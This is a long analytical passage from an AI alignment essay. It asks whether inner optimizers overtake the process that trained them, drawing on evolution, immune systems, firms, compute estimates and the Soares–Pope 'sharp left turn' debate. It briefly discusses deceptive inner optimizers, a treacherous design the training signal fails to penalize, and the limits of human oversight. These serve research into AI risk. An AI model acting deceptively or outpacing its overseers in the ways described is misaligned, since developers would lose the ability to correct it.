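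The answer depends on how much a search saves compared with storing its results. If the number of search steps grows exponentially with input size, then a circuit that runs the search and a table of all the answers both grow exponentially too, so neither has a clear advantage. Hubinger's premise is much more plausible for tasks where learning is fast and the possible inputs are extremely varied.

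Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property would do. The proof therefore also applies to relative capability. If the smallest circuit for some set of tasks finds a model that is more capable than the search that found it, then there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit does the same. The proof doesn't show that this ever happens and, as the same reader pointed out, shows only that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to one about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than he had stated, but thought that the details about search were needed to make the assumptions plausible.

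In 2021, Christiano called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question, but he still saw some hope for penalties on computation. If a penalized search were both safe and competitive, a person judging the system's answers could prefer those the system found by running the same kind of search internally. He thought it was "totally unclear" whether this would work at every level. Hubinger had posed a similar problem in 2019, asking which training processes produce models that would use the same training process themselves.

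One objection in the 2022 discussion of penalties on computation was that search isn't the most efficient solution for modern tasks and architectures, and that gradient descent doesn't select for small circuits. Ordinary training mostly favours small weights rather than few calculations. The objection gives some reason not to apply Hubinger's result directly to today's networks, but it also implies that these networks lack any protection the smallest circuit might have offered.

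### Access without insight

Gradient descent has better access to its network than the planner in the toy model has to the aliens, because it computes gradients from the network's internal values. But the update rule uses these values only to change the weights, so gradient descent can't do what Taylor's first argument requires, which is to learn a fact from the network and then act on it.

Suppose a network has somehow found both working rocket designs and outputs the treacherous one. If the loss depends only on the zeros in the hash, the two designs score equally well, and training does not favour the safe one. If the loss also penalizes a first bit of 1, training favours the safe design, but only because somebody thought to add that penalty. In both cases, the designs are represented in the network but not in gradient descent.

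The developers would have to supply the insight, and Christiano set a demanding standard for anyone in that role. To be more capable than the system in the sense that matters, an overseer must know every particular thing the system knows. Greater general intelligence isn't enough, though the overseer doesn't have to understand everything the system does.

An intelligent AI that trains a network by gradient descent faces the same problem as the developers. It could have far more insight than any update rule, but it would stay ahead of the network only if it could understand what the network had learned without using more resources than it was willing to commit.

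## Natural selection, human beings and other nested optimizers

Natural selection produces brains without understanding how they work, just as gradient descent does with networks. It still produced human beings, the only widely accepted case of an inner optimizer that became more capable than its base optimizer. Humans surpass natural selection on several measures, but not all, and a single case is much stronger evidence that this can happen than that it happens often.

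### Speed, foresight and valleys

According to *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky doesn't find this surprising, because selection began by accident and has hardly improved since, whereas brains are the result of millions of years of selection.

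These figures exaggerate the difference, because a program someone can write in an afternoon is easier to design than a wing. Flight is a fairer comparison because both optimizers achieved it. The ancestors of birds took millions of years to evolve flight, while the Wright brothers took four years to get from their first kite experiments in 1899 to a powered aeroplane in 1903. The gap is enormous even after a generous allowance for the fact that the brothers had birds to study and engines that other people had invented.

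Selection also lacks foresight. A mutation spreads because it helps its carriers now, even if a different mutation would be more useful to their descendants in a thousand generations. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern notes that people can plan for events that will affect reproduction only decades later, and for events they will never observe, such as the success of their descendants.

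Like gradient descent, natural selection has trouble reaching a better design when the intermediate designs are worse than the current one. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit through the back of the eye. Octopus eyes have no blind spot because the fibres run behind those cells. Turning the vertebrate retina around would take many changes, and animals with only some of them would presumably see worse.

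An engineer can make two changes to a design at once, even if they improve it only together and each would be harmful alone. Natural selection has to wait for both to arise by mutation. Suppose each mutation arises in one birth in 100 million. In a population with a million births per generation, each appears about once in 100 generations, but both appear in the same newborn only about once in ten billion generations. The wait is shorter if carriers of the first mutation survive long enough for the second to arise among their descendants, and much shorter for bacteria, which have vastly larger populations.

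Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, list other inefficiencies of natural selection. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A human breeder who kept records of mutations and their effects would learn from them.

Animal brains had speed and some foresight long before humans evolved, but each species could solve only a narrow range of problems. In Yudkowsky's examples, a bee can't work out how to build a dam and a beaver can't work out how to build a hive, although natural selection produced both builders. People can design hives, dams and many things that selection never made, and can record the designs for others to improve. How much of this ability comes from culture rather than from the individual brain is disputed.

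### Where selection is still ahead

Humans have surpassed natural selection more in designing artifacts than in designing brains. Yudkowsky remarks that discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, did not make its discoverer a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Science and writing have improved how people think, but they depend on a brain that selection produced and nobody has redesigned, so telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment achieves nothing.

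Living cells are an even clearer case. In good conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes, using sugar and a few simple chemicals. It copies the machinery that does the copying and repairs damage to its DNA. Factories make robots, but no factory can turn raw materials into a complete copy of itself without outside help. Biologists can write a bacterium's genome on a computer, but they have generally had to put it into an existing living cell.

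The human body is even harder to match. Gwern points out that trillions of cells cooperate in it, sometimes for more than a century, and only a handful start a cancer. A developmental program in the genes builds the body from one cell, and more than 99% of people get the usual two eyes, two lungs and two legs.

When engineers can't work out a design in this area, they often use selection themselves. To improve an enzyme, a chemist may mutate its gene at random, test thousands of variants, keep the best and repeat. Farmers did something similar with wheat and dogs long before anyone knew about genes. People can therefore use the base optimizer's method for their own goals. They can't run it for three billion years, which may be why natural selection is still ahead in cell design. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that human engineering would soon overtake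 evolution in the remaining areas.

### How much computation each one used

Very rough estimates strongly suggest that people had fewer resources than natural selection, so greater resources probably don't explain why people are ahead. The estimates measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to predict when developers could afford to train an AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. One of the report's six reference points is the total computation of evolution, as a soft upper limit on what developers should need. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

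10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first figure is the time since neurons appeared, about a billion years ago. The other two are based on the assumptions that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Before agriculture, all human brains together had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than a ten-millionth of that. Simulating one neuron takes from a few operations per second to billions, depending on the level of detail. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take a computer that performs 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second,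 though the inputs they list seem to give a low end of about 10³⁴. Over a full year, their published range equals 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, which includes Cotra's figure.

The main source on the computing power needed to match a single brain is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Estimates based on the signals between neurons range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

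A person's first 30 years last about 10⁹ seconds, and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. The following totals assume 30 years of life for each of them.

| | Central estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| One human brain over 30 years | 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| All human brains so far | 10³⁵ | 10³³ to 10³⁷ |

By the central estimates, everything people have ever designed took about a millionth of the brain computation that went into evolution, and a single lifetime took about 1 part in 10¹⁷. The human advantage therefore seems to come from a better method rather than greater resources. The comparison favors people in one respect, because evolution's computation produced their method.

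The figure for evolution is also an odd measure of the base optimizer. Nearly all of the 10⁴¹ operations took place in the nervous systems of animals, which selection produced. Selection itself performs almost no arithmetic, because it only leaves some animals with more offspring than others. The figure therefore mostly measures computation done by the base optimizer's products rather than by the base optimizer itself.

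Estimates of evolution's computation differ widely, partly because they answer different questions. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's calculation leaves out the environment in which the animals lived. Ahuja and Schmidt's survey of criticisms puts his estimate for simulating an environment at between about 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside Cotra's total of 10⁴¹. Another critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution actually used from the computation people would need to simulate it. Only the first matters for comparing selection with human designers, because both could test things in the real world without having to simulate it.

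Another approach starts from the solar energy the Earth has received. Ege Erdil converted this energy into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human body and the human brain, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP respectively. They regard these as upper limits. Both are below Cotra's figure, which may therefore be somewhat high.

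It is much less certain how much of that computation went into finding intelligence, because selection also worked on digestion, camouflage and resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer who evolved intelligence deliberately could use perhaps 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's total leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is what one brain computes in ten seconds. So these estimates support the claim that selection used far more computation than people have, but they don't show how much a good search would have needed.

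### Many learners, one general designer

Almost any animal that learns has overtaken natural selection in the narrow sense of adapting faster, so humans are not special by this measure. A rat that gets sick after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that food from then on. Selection could produce the same aversion only if rats that ate the food left fewer offspring over many generations.

Such animals are old and widespread. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom note that octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants,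 whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass a mirror test of self-recognition.

How often selection produces something more capable than itself depends heavily on the measure. Species across much of the animal kingdom can learn a particular thing faster than selection can, but of the million or more known species, only humans became general designers whose results accumulate.

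However, one in a million would be a poor estimate of the probability. Species are related, so they aren't independent trials, and most were probably never under much pressure to become more intelligent. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from what it learns.

The first species of general designers may also prevent others from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have driven many species extinct, including all other hominids, and have taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If this is typical, observers would usually find only one such species, even on a planet where general designers evolve easily.

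### What a sample of one supports

Whether intelligence like ours evolves on one in ten planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everybody who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Human beings prove that natural selection can produce a better designer than itself. Whether their existence is also evidence of how likely this was depends on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which philosophers dispute.

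Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. A person who knows this wakes up and learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once she learns it, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is itself evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, and equally likely afterwards.

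The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve, by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution would produce many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. Practically no fossil could overturn such a claim, which would make most biologists uncomfortable. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

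Under the self-sampling assumption, human existence is no evidence of how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve, so we have to look at other evidence. Octopuses are not our ancestors, so our existence did not guarantee that they would be intelligent. Their intelligence suggests that evolving a fairly sophisticated brain from a simple nervous system isn't extremely hard. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three interpretations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be one very improbable step between the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus and ours. Or the common ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

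The last possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, both inherited from a common ancestor. Crows, elephants and people also share the Earth's history, so if the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs allowed bigger brains to evolve on land, all three benefited from the same chance event.

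Timing provides another clue. Imagine someone who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and suppose that we hear only about people who succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years to pick will, in the successes, take less than an hour, and it will look much like a lock that normally takes ten hours. Shulman and Bostrom, following Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson, treat very improbable steps in evolution in the same way. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets where all the steps succeed in time, the fraction that finish as early as the Earth did is therefore

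(time used ÷ time available)ⁿ.

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which probably had another 1.1 billion habitable years left. If this required seven hard steps, only about 21% of the planets where intelligent life evolved would have finished so early, and if it required twenty, only about 1% would have. So there were probably few hard steps, and under the same model it is very likely that at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

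Those 6 million years include the change from a clever ape to a general designer. The model allows one hard step in that period, but we can't tell from the timing how hard it was, just as we can't tell from a lock-picker's success within an hour which lock would normally take a million years. The human case therefore doesn't show whether selection, given an ape and a few million years, would produce general designers fairly often or almost never.

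Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't "cripple" the argument from evolution that human-level AI is feasible, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) endorses how they separate biased from unbiased evidence. But estimating how often inner optimizers surpass base optimizers requires much more than the claim that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, which is all the evolutionary argument needs.

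If intelligence is hard to evolve, the search that found it also covered many planets, and Earth was only a small part of it. In Ahuja and Schmidt's survey, correcting for this raises the estimate of evolution's computation by up to six orders of magnitude.

### Immune systems and firms

Like the brain, the immune system of humans and other jawed vertebrates is a fast optimizer inside a slower one. It searches for antibodies, the proteins that attach to germs. Before any infection occurs, the body joins gene segments at random to make millions of different antibody-producing cells. Cells that bind an invader multiply, and as they do, their antibody genes mutate roughly a million times as fast as other genes. The cells that bind best multiply further, so within weeks the body has much better antibodies than it started with.

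The immune system's search uses the same method as natural selection and also lacks foresight. It outperforms natural selection only at matching new germs, and only because each round takes hours or days instead of a human generation. Most of its results are lost when the animal dies. Lampreys have a similar system made of different molecules, so this kind of search seems to have evolved at least twice. It may therefore not be especially hard for selection to produce a narrow inner optimizer that is much faster than selection itself.

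Gwern describes many such systems as having two levels. The outer process is slow and needs a lot of experience, but it responds directly to real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy. It trains and constrains an inner process, which learns faster but may learn the wrong thing.

One of Gwern's main examples is a firm in a market. If a firm's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about millions of decisions on whom to hire, where to rent and what to advertise. A market can compare firms' products, but someone inside a firm has to work out how to make them. Large companies do this by planning, sometimes with software that optimizes millions of variables together. They have far more foresight than the market and learn from far fewer failures.

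An inner optimizer may have the wrong target. A firm might judge itself by its number of daily users and look healthy while it loses money on each of them. Eventually it runs out of money. This can take decades, as it did for the American retailer Sears. The slow outer process therefore keeps a kind of control over an inner optimizer that is better at nearly everything.

Firms are a weaker example than immune systems or brains of an optimizer surpassing the process that produced it. Natural selection accumulates improvements because organisms copy themselves. Gwern points out that firms vary and fail but can't copy themselves as a bacterium can, since a new division may have nothing of what made its parent successful. He thinks this is why the average firm seems little more efficient than one from 50 years ago, apart from gains from new technology. Most of a firm's ability to plan came from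 its founders and employees, rather than being built up by the market over generations of firms.

### Evolving a better learner

A slow outer search may also improve a faster learner without itself getting better at the task. Midler and Vazquez (2026) tried this with small neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent and then scored it. The best networks' offspring inherited the weights their parent had *before* training, with some random changes. What a network learned could therefore affect how many offspring it had, but the offspring did not inherit what it had learned. Biologists call the influence of such learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

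On the first task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, the evolved networks did no better without further practice than untrained ones. They kept the pole up for about 5 time steps on average, compared with about 7 for an untrained network. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both reached the maximum of 1,000 steps.

The second task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly. The evolved networks again did badly at first but then learned much faster. A network with random starting weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

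If each generation had 100 networks, as in the researchers' ordinary evolutionary algorithm, 4,000 generations with 100 passes per network would take 40 million passes. Each later learner saves about 1,450 passes, so about 28,000 learners would have to benefit before the total savings exceeded the passes used. Natural selection can reach that many learners because every descendant inherits the improvement.

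The journal *eLife*, which published the study with its reviews in August 2026, called the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer doubted that heredity could carry a complete set of weights, and wanted a comparison with networks that repeatedly train a little and receive random noise, without selection, to find out how much selection contributed. The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of one from 2020 and noted that Hinton and Nowlan had modelled something similar in 1987. This reviewer also suspected that the results depended strongly on the settings, because the networks trained for 100 passes in each generation and needed only slightly more to master the task.

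The researchers supplied the fast learning method, ordinary gradient descent, and evolution only set its starting point. So even if the result holds up, the experiment supports the idea that a slow search can make a faster one more efficient, but doesn't show that a slow search can produce a faster one.

### Memes and genes

An outer process can constrain an inner one only if it reacts in time. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai argued on the SL4 mailing list that genes no longer react in time to constrain human beings. He asked why whole societies have fallen below replacement birth rates while they are richer than ever before. He later republished the text as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

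Wei Dai's answer is that harmful memes began to change too quickly for genes to keep up. Memes are the ideas and habits that people pick up from one another, and they can spread even if they reduce the number of children their carriers have. In his account, selection had produced two safeguards against this. One was a set of inborn desires, which birth control made easy to satisfy without having children. The other was a set of beliefs, learned in childhood, that justified having children, above all the belief in a God who wants people to be fertile. He thought that better communication, from the printing press onward, had let harmful memes change too quickly for these beliefs as well.

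Human inventions can plausibly spread faster than natural selection can respond to them. Yudkowsky estimates that selection needs hundreds of generations to have any effect, but only about 23 have passed since Gutenberg, and the contraceptive pill spread around the world in fewer than three.

Some readers doubted that memes cause low birth rates. One pointed to experiments in which crowded rats and mice, which have no ideology, also bred at only about the replacement rate. Another replied that hunter-gatherer families who share one room live closer together than people in Tokyo, most of whom have their own room. Others attributed the growth of cities to jobs and cheap transport rather than the appeal of city life in films.

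Wei Dai's claim about relative speed could be right even if he was wrong about why birth rates fell. Selection continues, since any inherited tendency to want more children will still spread if it leads people to have more. But selection would take many generations to have much effect, and by then the conditions it was adapting people to would probably have changed again.

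## Whether the comparison with evolution carries over to machine learning

Some writers on AI safety expect gradient descent to abruptly produce an optimizer more capable than itself, as natural selection did with humans. Others think human capabilities rose abruptly for a reason that doesn't apply to machine learning. The two groups disagree about how much brains learn between one step of selection and the next, how much of that learning is passed on, and whether AI training contains anything similar.

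### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point take a "sharp left turn" and start working very well in domains far beyond their training. He imagines a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats. Humans landed on the Moon without first going through many generations of selection against bad rocket engineers, and he expects capable AI to generalize in the same way.

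His main evidence is that natural selection eventually produced humans, who far outperform every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He thinks good reasoning is an attractor, because many kinds of training reward the same habits of accurate and useful thought. He considers the turn so dangerous because he thinks nothing comparable pulls a system toward its developers' goals. He is not describing an AI that rewrites its own code, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

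Soares mentions three common replies: that natural selection wasn't a very intelligent optimizer, that humans weren't so far above the evolutionary trend, and that the decisive step was the invention of culture. He chose not to argue with them there, and he didn't specify what process inside an AI would produce the sharp left turn. Pope (2023), a critic, gives the version of the argument that bears on relative capability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. As he reads the argument, gradient descent will create some inner process that gains capabilities much faster than gradient descent can add them.

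### Pope's objection

The objection has three premises:

1. In most animals, each generation learns through billions of small steps and then dies, taking what it learned with it. Only genes carry anything forward.
2. Culture let humans pass on part of what they learned, and progress sped up enormously because so much learning had been going to waste.
3. AI training doesn't waste learning on anything like this scale.

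If all three are true, the leap in human capabilities is no reason to expect one in AI. Pope thinks brains improved smoothly as they grew, and that this mattered little until what they learned could accumulate, so the leap didn't require a sudden improvement in brains.

He supports the second premise with a calculation that assumes a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each person then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of this learning enters the culture, culture gains about 120,000 updates' worth per generation, so he concludes that it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

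The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope considers this conservative because a brain update probably accumulates more information. But in the earlier example, Hledík and colleagues' ceiling for a sexual population of 1,000 was 2,000 bits per generation. If selection reached that ceiling and each brain update stored one bit, culture would be only 60 times as fast as selection. Counting a whole population of brains instead of one would raise the ratio again. The figure of 100,000 is therefore very uncertain, although the history of human technology leaves little doubt that culture is much faster.

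For the third premise, Pope points to how developers use their computing power. An evolution-like method would start millions of small learners from scratch, let each take billions of steps, make one adjustment to the design and delete them all. Developers instead use most of their computation on a single large training run. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the preparatory tuning used as much computation as the final run. He also cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

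When developers train a new model from scratch, they discard the computation used to train earlier ones. However, each leading model takes far more computation to train than the last. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest one, so recovering their computation would add little.

Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times the optimization power of the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. He suggests that anyone worried about having done this by accident should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does.

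Pope thinks sudden progress could still happen if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects smaller jumps than the jump that human culture produced.

### How much evidence one leap provides

Suppose a leap like ours was certain if optimizers in general tend to produce such leaps, and had a 1% chance otherwise. Observing it would then favour the general tendency by 100 to 1. When a critic challenged his post, Pope answered that the leap was almost certain either way, because the waste of learning in evolution was enough to cause it. If he is right, the ratio is close to 1 to 1, and the observation is almost no evidence about AI.

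The critic argued that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely count that as evidence against a sharp turn in AI, so the leap that did happen must be evidence for one. The inference is valid, but the evidence may be extremely weak. If a gradual history was very unlikely whether or not AI will take a sharp turn, then learning that it didn't happen barely changes the probability of a sharp turn. Pope thought such a history was close to impossible and said it would overturn most of his ideas about how optimizers gain capabilities.

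The same critic thought the two routes to sudden progress that Pope allows, AI systems doing AI research and AI systems gathering data, look a lot like culture, in which people work out how to teach others and create material to teach them with. Pope judged the resemblance low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. He also objected to reasoning from resemblance at all. He thought one should instead work out what caused the human leap and ask whether AI development contains the same causes in the same arrangement.

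That is a good standard, but it requires knowing what caused the human leap.

### What happened with culture

Another critic doubted that natural selection had left nearly all of the benefit of passing on learned information unused until humans came along. Animals have many ways to pass on information without genes, including imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. The critic took this as a sign that monkeys can copy a great deal of behaviour from their parents. If passing on learned information was so valuable and animals already had the means, it would be strange for selection to have made so little use of them.

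A reader answered that these channels are far weaker than speech. A young beaver benefits from its parents' dam, but there is no sign that beavers learn to copy the dams they grew up in. An animal can also imitate a movement without learning the reason for it. On this view, the first premise needs only a small correction to say that animals pass on some of what they learn, but later generations don't keep improving it.

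The critic proposed instead that culture started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas rather than genes were copied and selected. Such a process has a threshold. If 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to 0.9 others on average, fewer than one person knows it after 50 rounds, but if the average is 1.1, nearly 12,000 people do. A slight improvement in memory or communication could therefore have had enormous consequences, even if only a modest amount of learning had gone to waste before.

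The critic illustrated the same idea with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to transmit plenty of information and lacked only those bits. If the human leap was anything like that, AI could also have undiscovered thresholds, and comparing learning rates wouldn't reveal them.

The critic agreed with Pope that we know too little about human evolution to draw strong conclusions from it about sudden leaps. This weakens Soares's case, but the critic thought that the same ignorance also undermines Pope's claim to have explained the leap away. Modern humans are also poor evidence of what started the leap, because thousands of generations have since adapted to life with culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but it doesn't follow that their ancestors became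 dogs because they were unusually harmless.

Some readers thought that AI might get an even larger boost from culture than early humans did. Among early humans, sharing ideas and listening for them were each of little use without the other. An AI has centuries of writing available from the start. If it became good enough to judge what it reads and build one insight on another, that writing might quickly become more useful to it. This is speculative, but the gain would be sudden and wouldn't depend on how much computation was wasted beforehand.

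### Weights or code

The usual comparison treats a network's weights as its genes, since an optimizer gradually adjusts both. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that the genome corresponds to the code that trains the network. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability.)

| In humans | Usual comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
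|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and revising the code |
| Genome | Trained weights | Training code |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning by the network while it runs | Gradient descent |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The network's behaviour after that learning | The trained network's behaviour |

The small size of the human genome supports Byrnes. The genome takes up less than a gigabyte, only part of which could encode knowledge, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes later conceded that the number of synapses does not measure how much information they store, but he still thinks that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. A language model's weights contain facts about history and chemistry, so in this respect they are more like an adult brain than a genome.

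His comparison changes what the human case implies about relative capability. Brains learning faster than natural selection would correspond to gradient descent finding solutions that engineers could not write by hand. This has already happened, since nobody can write down the rules that a good image classifier uses. Under his comparison, the human case gives no reason to expect a trained network to learn faster than gradient descent.

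One commenter defended the usual comparison with evolution because training shapes a network's large-scale structure much as evolution shaped the brain's. Training can turn some layers into a vision system and others into a language system, and the commenter expected that it would eventually determine how the network updates its own weights. If that happened, gradient descent would be designing a learner, and both comparisons would partly fit.

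### Solving the same problem twice

Byrnes argues against a scenario for reaching AGI in which people run an automated search, the search does most of the design work, and the resulting system is generally intelligent without further help from the search. He considers any two of these plausible together, but not all three.

Automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rely on fairly simple principles. If testing a candidate learning algorithm takes a month and gives only a pass or a fail, ten years of consecutive tests would provide at most 120 bits of information. That is enough to choose good settings for a learning algorithm that people designed, but probably not enough to invent one from scratch. Running many tests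 in parallel would help, but it would be very expensive.

A search could save time by producing a system that already knows a lot and can keep learning by itself. But stored knowledge and the ability to learn compete in training. If the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions, a network that already knows biology has less need to learn from the book. This conflict didn't arise in evolution because the genome is too small to hold the knowledge.

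Byrnes also argues that such a system would have to solve the central problem of AI twice. Gradient descent can already build up knowledge in the weights. The inner learner would have to do the same by an entirely different method, which nobody had designed or understood, and store the results in the network's temporary activations. He expects developers to find it easier to leave the original learning algorithm running while people use the system. The system could then become very capable without any inner optimizer overtaking gradient descent.

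Byrnes also expects an inner learner to run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it may have to use matrix multiplications that are much less efficient than an ordinary sorting program. He thinks this could make the whole system several orders of magnitude slower. A commenter expected a slowdown well below a factor of ten, because developers can choose architectures whose basic operations suit both the hardware and a wide range of algorithms.

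Other readers doubted that people would remain the main designers of learning algorithms. One mentioned an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. Byrnes calculated that the search chose among at most 2¹⁰⁴ options, and the researchers had made sure that these included known methods. People had still written the surrounding program, which was probably thousands of lines long.

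Language models posed a more serious challenge. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, so training had already produced a learner that nobody designed. One commenter expected models to do this with longer and longer texts. They had been somewhat disappointed by progress in meta-learning, but concluded only that training a capable inner learner might need 10³³ operations rather than 10²⁸.

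Byrnes and his opponent disagreed about whether a system about as capable as a person could manage without changing its weights after training. Byrnes thought it couldn't. He argued that someone who repairs bicycles for a living learns thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider, and the right one comes to mind when it's needed. A pile of notes becomes harder to search as it grows. He also doubted that anybody could learn linear algebra without changing their synapses, because it has too many new ideas that depend on one another. His opponent thought that an external memory the system can read and write might serve the same purpose, with developers still retraining the weights from time to time, perhaps after days of use.

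### Counting steps between updates

At first sight, transformers seem badly suited to running a search. The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* (2025) points out that search algorithms repeat the same operation many times. Genes build neurons that can fire over and over, so a single mutation can improve a process that runs throughout an animal's life. But in one pass through a transformer, each weight is used only once. To repeat a search step, the network needs copies of it in several layers, and gradient descent has no obvious way to coordinate them.

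This is a good argument about a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for every token, or piece of text, it writes. A model that writes out its reasoning therefore has the missing loop, although it may not use the loop for search.

Developers now train models to reason this way by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem at length, a checker scores the result, and the training algorithm updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In 2025 a reader asked Pope whether this made the comparison with evolution more apt, since very long chains of reasoning on hard problems seemed close to meeting his three conditions.

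The ratio of inner to outer steps gives a rough answer. The table counts each token as an inner step and each weight update as an outer step. The AI figures are round numbers chosen for illustration and assume 500 attempts per update.

| Case | Inner steps in one attempt or lifetime | Inner steps per outer step | Pope's 1.2 billion ÷ steps in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,200,000 |
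| Long reasoning | 30,000 | 15 million | 40,000 |
| Hours of work with tools | 1 million | 500 million | 1,200 |
| One human generation, one brain | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1 |
| One human generation, 10,000 brains | 1.2 billion | 12 trillion | 1 |

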